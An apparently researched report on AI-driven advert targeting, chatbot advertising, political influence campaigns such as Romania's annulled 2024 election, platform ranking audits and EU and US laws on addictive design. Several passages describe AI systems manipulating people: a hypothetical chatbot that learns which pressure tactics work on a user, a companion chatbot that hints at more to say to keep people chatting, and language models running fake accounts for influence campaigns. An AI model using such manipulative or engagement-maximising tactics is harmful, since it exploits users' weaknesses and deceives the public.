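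Generative AI increases the number of advert versions a platform can test. Meta and Google offer tools that rewrite an advert's text and produce new images or video from a few product pictures. The platform can then show the versions to users and favour the ones that sell. A platform with these sales data has little need for the marketing tools that other firms have built on brain-encoding models.

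Kopp goes further and argues that choosing which people see which adverts "functions as susceptibility assessment", whatever the platform calls it. This is true in that the system predicts who will respond, but people respond for many reasons. Someone who clicks on an umbrella advert during a week of rain is susceptible only in a harmless sense, and the estimated action rate does not distinguish this from a weakness for false urgency. The auction formula supports the claim that systems can exploit weaknesses, but it does not show how often they do.

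Outside audits have confirmed another of the report's claims, that delivery can favour certain groups even when the advertiser does not. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook, all with the same target audience. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 90% male for lumber jobs. Kopp argues that a platform can similarly steer adverts towards teenagers without knowing anyone's age. Audits of this kind measure who sees an advert, which internal messages cannot establish, but not whether it persuaded them.

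### Adverts in chatbots

A chatbot's operator can earn money from advertisers by showing adverts next to the conversation, or by using what people say there to choose adverts elsewhere. Of nine companies, Kopp lists seven as "confirmed or likely" to do at least one of these: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI.

Meta has confirmed the second practice. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise both posts and adverts. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political views for this purpose. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

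In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The adverts are labelled and appear below the answer when a sponsored product is relevant to the conversation. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. It also promised to show no adverts to users it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation. The company also said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

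If OpenAI keeps to these rules, advertisers buy a good position below an independent answer, but the chatbot does not promote their products. In the most effective condition of the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot itself did the selling.

Kopp describes a much more ambitious system, in which a chatbot remembers what has worked on a user and decides whether to lead with scarcity, social proof or an emotional appeal. Companies have the technology to build this, since chatbots already have memory and can follow a sponsor's instructions. But neither company's announcement describes such a system, and OpenAI's rules would forbid it in ChatGPT. So far, experiments support the fears about tailored persuasion in chat better than evidence of commercial practice does.

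Meta's use of chats raises a different concern, because people tell chatbots things that Meta could only infer from clicks in a feed, including their worries and what they are thinking of buying. Someone who asks how to feel less tired at work may be describing a health problem or looking for a better mattress. Whether Meta may use the conversation depends on how its software classifies it, and users cannot check the classification.

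### Who can see which response the system used

In the shoe example, the company sees how many pairs it sold and which version of the advert sold them. The platform may also break the figures down by age or region, but it does not report that Ben bought because the warning made him anxious. Ben sees one advert, and possibly a short explanation that mentions his age and an interest in running, but he does not see Anna's version. Engineers at the platform can inspect the data that went into a prediction, but the model stores what it has learned across very many parameters, few of which correspond to a recognisable motive such as a fear of missing out.

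This makes responsibility hard to assign. The sponsor can truthfully say it only asked for sales, and the operator can truthfully say it only predicted them. A court might not find a person who chose to exploit Ben's anxiety. Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, which depends on whether a system can be understood as planning around the effects of its behaviour, would still apply to the system.

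When a model finds users' psychological weaknesses through trial and error, future lawsuits can uncover less. People at Meta discussed teenagers' psychology and wrote down their conclusions in the "Teen Fundamentals" presentation, but a model working by trial and error produces no such record. Kopp notes that some systems now make inferences about a person in the moment, act on them and discard them, so there may not even be a stored profile for a plaintiff to demand.

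Direct access to the systems would help more than documents. Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will be able to examine its systems and raw data and report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. The auditor will check whether Meta carries out the agreed protections for teenagers, not how its adverts persuade people. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outside researchers are unlikely to see the figures.

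Sponsors can measure an advert's effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and comparing sales, and both Meta and Google offer such tests. Suppose 600 of 100,000 people who could see the shoe advert buy a pair, and so do 540 of 100,000 people from whom the platform withheld it. The advert caused about 60 sales, even if the platform's ordinary report attributes all 600 to it. These two figures can differ widely because a system that looks for likely buyers will find many people who were going to buy anyway. The test wouldn't show whether the extra 60 buyers responded to the sole, the price or the warning that only two pairs were left.

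## What audits and investigations show about political and state uses

Parties, interest groups and states that pay for influence have more trouble measuring whether it worked than a shoe company, which can count sales after an advert. Ballots are secret, so these sponsors usually have only surveys and turnout records to go by. Outsiders often don't know who the sponsor was.

Political sponsors have three main ways to use AI systems. They can buy or fake the engagement that a platform's ranking favours. They can control the ranking itself, by owning the platform or pressuring its owner. Or they can have language models write posts and run accounts.

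### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Four weeks earlier he had polled under 1%. He declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, especially on TikTok, which has about 9 million users in a country of 19 million. These figures come from *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online. In early December Romania's president declassified intelligence files that alleged a Russian campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Romania's top court annuls first round of presidential vote* (2024).

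According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), Georgescu's promoters appear to have used fake engagement, undisclosed payments to influencers, and gifts to TikTok livestreamers.

Romanian intelligence counted nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave supporters ready-made videos and told them to edit each one so that TikTok would treat it as original. They also suggested hashtags and emojis for comments under popular posts, including rival candidates' posts.

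According to VIGINUM, this flood of comments made Georgescu look like an emerging trend, so TikTok recommended him even to people who watched videos on other subjects. Suppose TikTok shows a video to 1,000 people and ten of them comment, a rate of 1%. If 100 coordinated accounts also watch it and all comment, the rate rises to 10%. A recommender that learns from comments will then tend to rank the video higher for everyone else. The Romanian outlet Recorder tried something similar, using a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments, and TikTok soon suggested that account to real users.

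In an influencer campaign during Romania's 2024 presidential election, about 130 accounts posted videos describing an ideal president without naming anyone, and most did not label them as paid, according to a declassified file from the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with the name of Călin Georgescu, one of the candidates. Influencers earned about €78 per 20,000 followers, and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, believes they did not know whom they were helping.

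Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman whom TikTok users called the platform's king, sent streamers virtual gifts, which livestream viewers can buy and streamers can exchange for money. Buciu (2026), in *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului*, reports that prosecutors counted 868 gifts from Peșchir to 105 users, worth $251,065, plus $39,161 in cryptocurrency. But the declassified files put his gifts at $381,000 or more, and the charges that VSquare described in 2025 came to $879,000. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) reports that, in transcripts from the case, Peșchir offered the campaign money and ways to lift its livestreams up TikTok's rankings.

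Prosecutors sent Peșchir to trial on 9 October 2026 for 874 alleged acts of voter bribery (Ilie 2026, *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*). He admits sending gifts but says he never made them conditional on anyone's political choice and had been giving streamers money for about two years. The gifts, which went to streamers, are the only rewards in the case that a sponsor handed out directly. The streamers' 105 votes could hardly have mattered in an election where Georgescu received over 2 million, so any large effect must have come from their viewers.

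### What remains disputed in Romania

TikTok told the European Commission on 7 December 2024 that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a 25,000-account network tied to Georgescu's campaign. The statement appears in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee that attacks European regulation of platforms. TikTok later announced that it had removed 27,199 fake accounts aimed at Romania. It said they mainly promoted the party Alliance for the Union of Romanians and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu.

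VSquare gives a nearly identical count for the removed network and puts its followers at 70,800, fewer than three per account. Accounts that mostly comment on other people's videos can affect the ranking even without followers.

The centre-right National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, paid for the influencer campaign, according to an investigation by the outlet Snoop that Euronews (2024) covered. Romania Insider (2025) reports in *Romania keeps investigating alleged frauds that derailed presidential elections* that the tax authority found no financial link between the campaign and Georgescu. The criminal case file describes Georgescu's supporters as having hijacked the Liberals' campaign, according to Buciu (2026) in *Stenograme*.

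The influencers' videos drew 2.4 million views. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports 1.4 billion total TikTok views for Georgescu. If the two counts are comparable, the influencers' videos made up less than 0.2% of the total, though they could have brought in other viewers.

Russia's role is also unsettled. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said that four companies with clear links to Russia had targeted Romanians during the campaign, and that since 2022 they had used nostalgic, conspiratorial and religious stories as well as stories about alternative medicine (Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025)). AdNow, an advertising firm with reported ties to the Kremlin, paid at least €2 million to Romanian media and influencers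 between 2016 and 2024, according to Romania Insider's *Media investigation shows Russian money for Romanian conspiracists* (2024). These payments are evidence of a long-running Russian effort in Romania, but they do not show who ordered the TikTok campaign.

VIGINUM traced one firm that offered influencers €1,000 a video to a group of companies linked to a Ukrainian advertising agency, but concluded that the sponsor was unknown. The House Judiciary Committee's staff used TikTok's statement to question whether Russia was involved but, as Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* points out, did not reach a conclusion. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that NATO, the EU and the UK had documented Russian interference well (Dumitrescu, in *US House of Representatives*).

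Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign produced. VIGINUM warns that being seen more often is not enough to explain why people vote for a candidate. Some viewers may already have been looking for an outsider, and heavy engagement could partly reflect popularity that the polls missed. Estimating the effect would require matching TikTok's records of what people saw with records of how they voted, which no one has.

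*Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024* (Costache, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened an inquiry in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of Romania's presidential election, and that the inquiry was still going on in October 2026. Over five weeks before the May 2025 rerun, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties.

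The campaign's organisers exploited the brain's reward system only through TikTok's ranking algorithm, which they knew promotes whatever people engage with. The evidence does not suggest that they measured or modelled how individual voters responded to rewards.

### A political group's targeted adverts

Political groups can also buy personalised exposure openly. In 2020 the progressive American organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, and allowed researchers to measure their effect. Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) describe the test in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*.

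Acronym used statistical models to pick 2 million people in five swing states who seemed persuadable and paid little attention to politics. The researchers randomly excluded some of them from the adverts, which ran for eight months, and then checked public records of who had voted. On average, the adverts did not change turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

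For every 100,000 Biden leaners, eight months of adverts led roughly 400 more people to vote, which could matter in a very close state. The experiment could not detect from the records whether anyone switched candidates, so it may have missed part of the effect. It also tested the campaign as a whole and not the value of personalisation, because no group received the same adverts assigned at random.

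In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested personalisation by using machine learning to choose which policy advert to show each person. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, this was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the best single advert. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of two policies, and matching adverts to more than one personal characteristic did not increase it.

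That last result is evidence against the idea that a campaign needs a detailed psychological profile. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, became notorious for claiming to target voters by personality. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff doubted its claims. Neither Acronym nor Tappin and colleagues modelled how people respond to reward, and even Cambridge Analytica's simpler claim about personality lacks good evidence.

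### Does TikTok's ranking favour China?

A state that controls a platform's ranking could influence users without fake accounts. American politicians have worried that China could do this through TikTok, because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

The most cited audit is *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), by Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, who work with the Network Contagion Research Institute. They created 24 new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen". TikTok returned far less content critical of China than the other two platforms did.

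Such a gap could arise without any interference. Tibetan activists may post elsewhere because they distrust TikTok, while travel bloggers post many videos of mountains there. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore compared the search results with the videos' likes and comments. On TikTok, users engaged with critical videos nearly four times as much as with favourable ones, yet searches returned nearly three times as many favourable ones. A ranking based on engagement would normally return more critical videos than favourable ones.

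This suggests interference, but likes and comments are only two of the signals a platform can use. People may comment angrily on a video about Tiananmen Square but spend longer watching one about pandas. The audit also covered search results on new accounts, whereas most TikTok users watch a feed based on their own history. TikTok has called the group's work flawed and said it was designed to reach a predetermined conclusion.

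Finkelstein and colleagues also surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that heavy TikTok users had a more positive view of China's human rights record. Younger or less political people may use TikTok more and care less about China's record, so a single survey cannot show that TikTok changed users' views. If the ranking did favour China, the audit would be evidence of censorship through ranking. Such censorship would have little to do with the brain's reward system, because TikTok would be showing users videos they found less engaging.

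An audit of TikTok's feed found a partisan skew with no obvious connection to Chinese interests. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 323 experiments with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Researchers trained each account on Democratic or Republican videos and then recorded what TikTok recommended. The Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos supporting their own side than the Democratic accounts did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Differences in likes, views, shares and comments did not explain the imbalance.

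Watch time, which outsiders can't see, might explain the skew. An audit with automated accounts can detect a skew but can't show who caused it, why, or whether it affected anyone's vote.

### The fight over TikTok's ownership

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on Americans and to manipulate what they saw. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, although the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it relied on the risk of data collection and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have justified the law on its own.

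President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale. The deal closed in January 2026, according to House Judiciary Committee staff. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company is to retrain the recommender on American users' data.

The change of ownership reduces China's ability to influence the ranking but gives that ability to other owners. Within days, users accused the new company of suppressing videos critical of Trump's immigration policy. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outside auditors could repeat the same searches and feed experiments at regular intervals to show whether the ranking changed after the owner did.

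### Experiments on X and Facebook

Owners of American platforms can adjust rankings too. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of owner Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Researchers need experiments to find out how a ranking affects people's views.

The seven-week experiment on X described earlier is the most informative about a platform's ordinary ranking. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. The algorithm made people who had previously used the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

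*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* reports that X's algorithmic feed favoured conservative content, and political activists over traditional news outlets. Users kept following some conservative activists afterwards. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The experiment also does not show that X's owner intended the shift, since a ranking trained on engagement could favour activists who are good at provoking replies.

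In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, they raised or lowered the number of these posts that 1,256 volunteers saw. People who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Seeing more of these posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

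The sadness and anger show that these posts affected people without pleasing them. X's ranking may still promote the posts if people reply to them, but neither experiment measured whether a reward process caused those replies. The effect on opinions may simply come from seeing more messages from one side.

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found much less. In one, Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users over three months. In another, Guess and colleagues removed reshared content. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes.

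These results contradict those from X less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts, whereas the Facebook experiments removed broad categories that included holiday photos. The Facebook experiments also took place near the end of an intense campaign, when users saw politics everywhere. Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can shift some political views slightly within weeks, and that the effect depends heavily on which posts the system promotes.

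### Campaigns that use language models

Sponsors without a platform can use language models to produce more posts at lower cost. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a news site with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite articles from other outlets. With the model, the site more than doubled its output and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, its AI-written articles were about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

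AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for running influence campaigns. The companies can see what the operators asked for, which outsiders can't, but they choose which cases to publish. A few campaigns from 2025 show how much the reach of such campaigns varies.

| Campaign | What AI did | Measured reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A commercial network that Anthropic reported in April 2025 | Chose when over 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment, and wrote their comments | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; no post went viral |
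| A probably Russian campaign before Germany's election, which OpenAI reported in June 2025 | Wrote posts in German against the US and NATO | 1,755 subscribers on Telegram; over 27,000 followers on X |
| A Russian-funded network before Moldova's September 2025 election, which the BBC infiltrated | Helped paid recruits to write posts | Over 23 million views on TikTok |

The network that Anthropic reported sold its services to clients in several countries. Anthropic said the network's methods resembled those of state campaigns but did not confirm that a state was behind it. The network aimed for long-lasting accounts rather than viral posts, so its lack of viral posts does not show that it failed. It also liked real users' posts, and Lindström and colleagues showed that likes can encourage people to post more often. Anthropic's report does not suggest that the operators used likes to train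 people to post more, and they could have had simpler reasons, such as making their accounts look friendly.

An undercover BBC reporter said that organisers in Moldova recruited people on Telegram, offered them about $170 a month and advised them to use ChatGPT for their posts. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) dates the operation to 2024 or earlier. The campaign's 23 million views are a lot for a country of 2.4 million people, but a view may last only a moment and one person can account for hundreds. The governing pro-European party, which the network attacked, won with just over half the vote. Nobody can tell from the view count whether it would have won by more without the campaign.

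A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows the limits of blocking a single model. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but an organisation may exaggerate its work when reporting to its superiors.

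The strongest allegation of personalised targeting concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of leaked documents that described a system for building psychological profiles and writing tailored messages for each target. The documents included files on 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles or a network of bots. The researchers found signs that the system had been used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but no signs of a campaign in the United States. If the system works as the documents describe, it could support model-based targeting, but its profiles cover people's beliefs and personalities, not how they learn from reward. In the other campaigns, reward mattered only to the extent that the platforms ranked posts by engagement.

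### Small audiences and small effects

Sceptics point out that covert campaigns often reach few people, and mostly those who already agree with them. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 US election. 1% of these people accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Exposure had no detectable relationship with changes in attitudes or votes.

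A campaign that uses language models to write a million posts still has to get people to read them. The hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had few opportunities to influence people and almost no effect.

But such studies can miss effects large enough to matter. If a campaign shifted the vote share of a party with about half the vote by half a percentage point, researchers would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the first round of the Romanian election, the second-placed candidate, who would have advanced to the runoff, beat the third by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than 9 million.

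Slow effects are even harder to detect. A campaign might make a view seem normal over several years, and by then few people who had never seen the campaign would be left for comparison. The X experiment gives this argument some support, because people continued to follow the accounts they had added. But the possibility of an undetected effect is not evidence that one occurred, and the same possibility exists for leaflets and television adverts. Platforms could reduce the uncertainty by shielding a random group of users from a suspected campaign for months and surveying them and other users, much as advertisers withhold an advert from some customers.

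## Laws that restrict reward-based influence

Almost no law mentions the brain's reward system, so a regulator that objects to a feed or an advert has to rely on laws about product features, choice, harm or data. The invented running app raised a runner's targets so that her streak of daily runs would break in the week of a shoe sale. If a law banned streaks, a regulator would only have to show that the app has them. Under a law about choice, it would have to show that the broken streak was likely to make her buy shoes she would otherwise not have bought. A law about harm would require evidence that the running or the spending hurt her, and a law about data would require evidence that the app used protected information, such as her health records. Features are the easiest to prove, but a ban on streaks would also take them away from people who like them and know how they work.

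### Features that encourage excessive use

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists addictive design, online profiling and dark patterns (interfaces that trick or pressure people) among the Act's targets. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies would have 12 months to comply once the Act entered into force.

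Article 17 covers addictive features, naming autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some exchanges with AI as features that can lead people to use a service compulsively or too much (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). It mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. Under Article 5, any breach of the Act's digital rules is automatically unfair, so a regulator would not have to show that a missing switch had changed anyone's behaviour.

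Domínguez de Olazábal is an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and her main complaint is that the Act leaves users to protect themselves. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (February 2026) had called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. The Commission considered and rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred an opt-in. People who answer such consultations are not a cross-section of the public, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users want. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, and the resulting irritation became an argument for weakening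 privacy law.

In early 2025 the Commission was considering stronger measures, namely turning such features off by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children, according to an account of lobbying against the Act that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) republished. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, now describes the aim as "more choice and control for consumers".

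A separate proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would give children more protection. Its Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to design or run their services in ways that are meant or likely to make minors use them compulsively or excessively (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The protections would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts supervised by a parent, and those aged 15 and over could open accounts without permission. The Act would also set rules for online games, AI companions and general chatbots.

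| | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | KIDS Act, Article 9 | California's feed law (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it protects | All consumers | Minors, and users whose age the provider has not established | Minors |
| What it targets | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks, certain AI interactions | Autoplay and endless feeds without real breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, pressure to return | Feeds that rank posts using data about the user |
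| What the operator must do | Largely, offer an off switch | Not design or run the service in this way | Get a parent's consent |
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Partly blocked by courts |

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok prefers the term "persuasive design", arguing that the science of digital addiction is still evolving and that screen time is a poor measure of harm. TikTok has a point about the science, since Gunschera and colleagues did not find the expected signs of addiction in social media users. But Article 9 refers to compulsive or excessive use, which a regulator could establish without showing that anyone has a disease.

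### Feed laws and free speech in the United States

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that stop platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Neither law requires evidence that a feed is addictive. A feed generally counts if it selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts the user has asked to see. The laws would therefore cover a personalised feed of gardening tips, but not a feed that showed every user the same gripping clips.

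The platforms' main defence is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform's choice of which posts to show can be protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. But it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave online. The more a company insists that its feed just gives people what they engage with, the weaker its claim to be expressing anything. Pure targeting by proxy might therefore get the least protection, but real feeds also use other criteria. For example, YouTube's ranking takes account of survey answers, and most platforms demote some posts under their own content rules.

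In September 2025 a federal appeals court ruled on NetChoice's challenge to California's law. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. The court declined to block the rule on feeds, because whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each platform, which a trade group could not establish for all its members at once. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it saw as a restriction on a particular kind of content. A lower court had already blocked the law's limits on notifications. In November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against the feed rule.

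Meta has since agreed, in its settlement with the states, to hide like counts from teenagers by default, a requirement the court would not let California impose by law.

The quality of the evidence could decide some of these cases. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation. Most brain studies of heavy social media users also show only correlation. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which found signs of self-control problems, is much stronger evidence, but all its participants were adults.

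### Effects on choice

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban traders from running websites and apps in ways that will probably trick or manipulate people, or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A regulator would not need to find a victim, because the test is whether deception or manipulation is likely. An annex lists ten deceptive designs that would always be unlawful, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

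Economic behaviour includes continuing to use a service, which Article 3(3) counts as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This matters because many operators earn money from attention, even when the user buys nothing. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion chatbot kept people about 82 seconds longer by hinting that it had one more thing to say. A regulator could argue that the hint distorted the decision to keep using the service. The company could answer that 82 seconds is not a material distortion, and that people are free to satisfy their curiosity.

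Sibony and colleagues welcome this clarification but have doubts about the Act's scope and coherence. They call its title a misnomer because the Act would govern unfair practices in ordinary shops as well as online. They also want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital part.

The Act also changes the test of who counts as vulnerable. Regulators may judge a practice that targets vulnerable people by its effect on them. The new test includes any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve of letting vulnerability come from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough, and stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to commercial pressure.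 A system that learns from clicks can exploit a user who is having a bad evening, but that may not be grave enough to meet the test.

Industry groups argued during the consultation that the EU did not need new rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, wrote that existing law already covered the practices, that a general duty of "fairness by design" would be vague, and that making companies prove their innocence would lead them to over-comply. Apple, Google and TikTok also said existing law was sufficient, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

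They are partly right, because the Digital Services Act already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included selling blue check marks that misled people about which accounts X had verified. But the ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices governed by consumer or data protection law. The 2005 directive fills some of the gap. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's review found that applying the directive to addictive features would require case-by-case analysis and that the lack of specific rules may create legal uncertainty. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the proposal because it would offer clearer guardrails.

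Stronger enforcement may matter more than the new definitions. Because the Act would be a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, and the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself. Article 35(6) would let it fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the 6% figure to an enforcement reform that the Commission proposed alongside the Act, and the two are meant to work together. The maximum fine that national authorities could impose would have to be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned.

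### Systemic risk and the case against TikTok

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which is already in force, require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create and take effective measures to reduce them. These risks include harm to elections and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission can win a case by showing that a platform overlooked a foreseeable risk or took measures that did not work. Unlike the plaintiffs in the US trials, it does not have to prove that scrolling made a particular teenager ill.

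The Act also sets more specific duties for recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what users see. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch campaign group, sued Meta over this requirement, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered the company to give Facebook and Instagram users a simple, lasting way to choose such a feed. Until then, the apps had returned users to the personalised feed after they switched away from it, and Meta appealed the ruling.

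Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default. They also tell platforms to give children's explicit signals priority over behavioural ones, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. This directly addresses targeting by proxy, because platforms would rank content by what a child says they want ahead of what holds their attention. The guidelines are not binding, but the KIDS Act would turn some of them into binding rules.

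The clearest success so far was against the rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching and liking videos and for inviting friends, and could exchange the points for things like gift vouchers. The European Commission opened a case within weeks because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. TikTok suspended the scheme, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The scheme was new and easy to separate from the rest of TikTok, so the company lost far less by withdrawing it than it would by changing its main feed.

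The case about the main app has moved more slowly. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok turn off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. In July it issued another preliminary finding, that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). The finding on "rabbit holes" followed in November.

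These findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and it could also offer commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could impose a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

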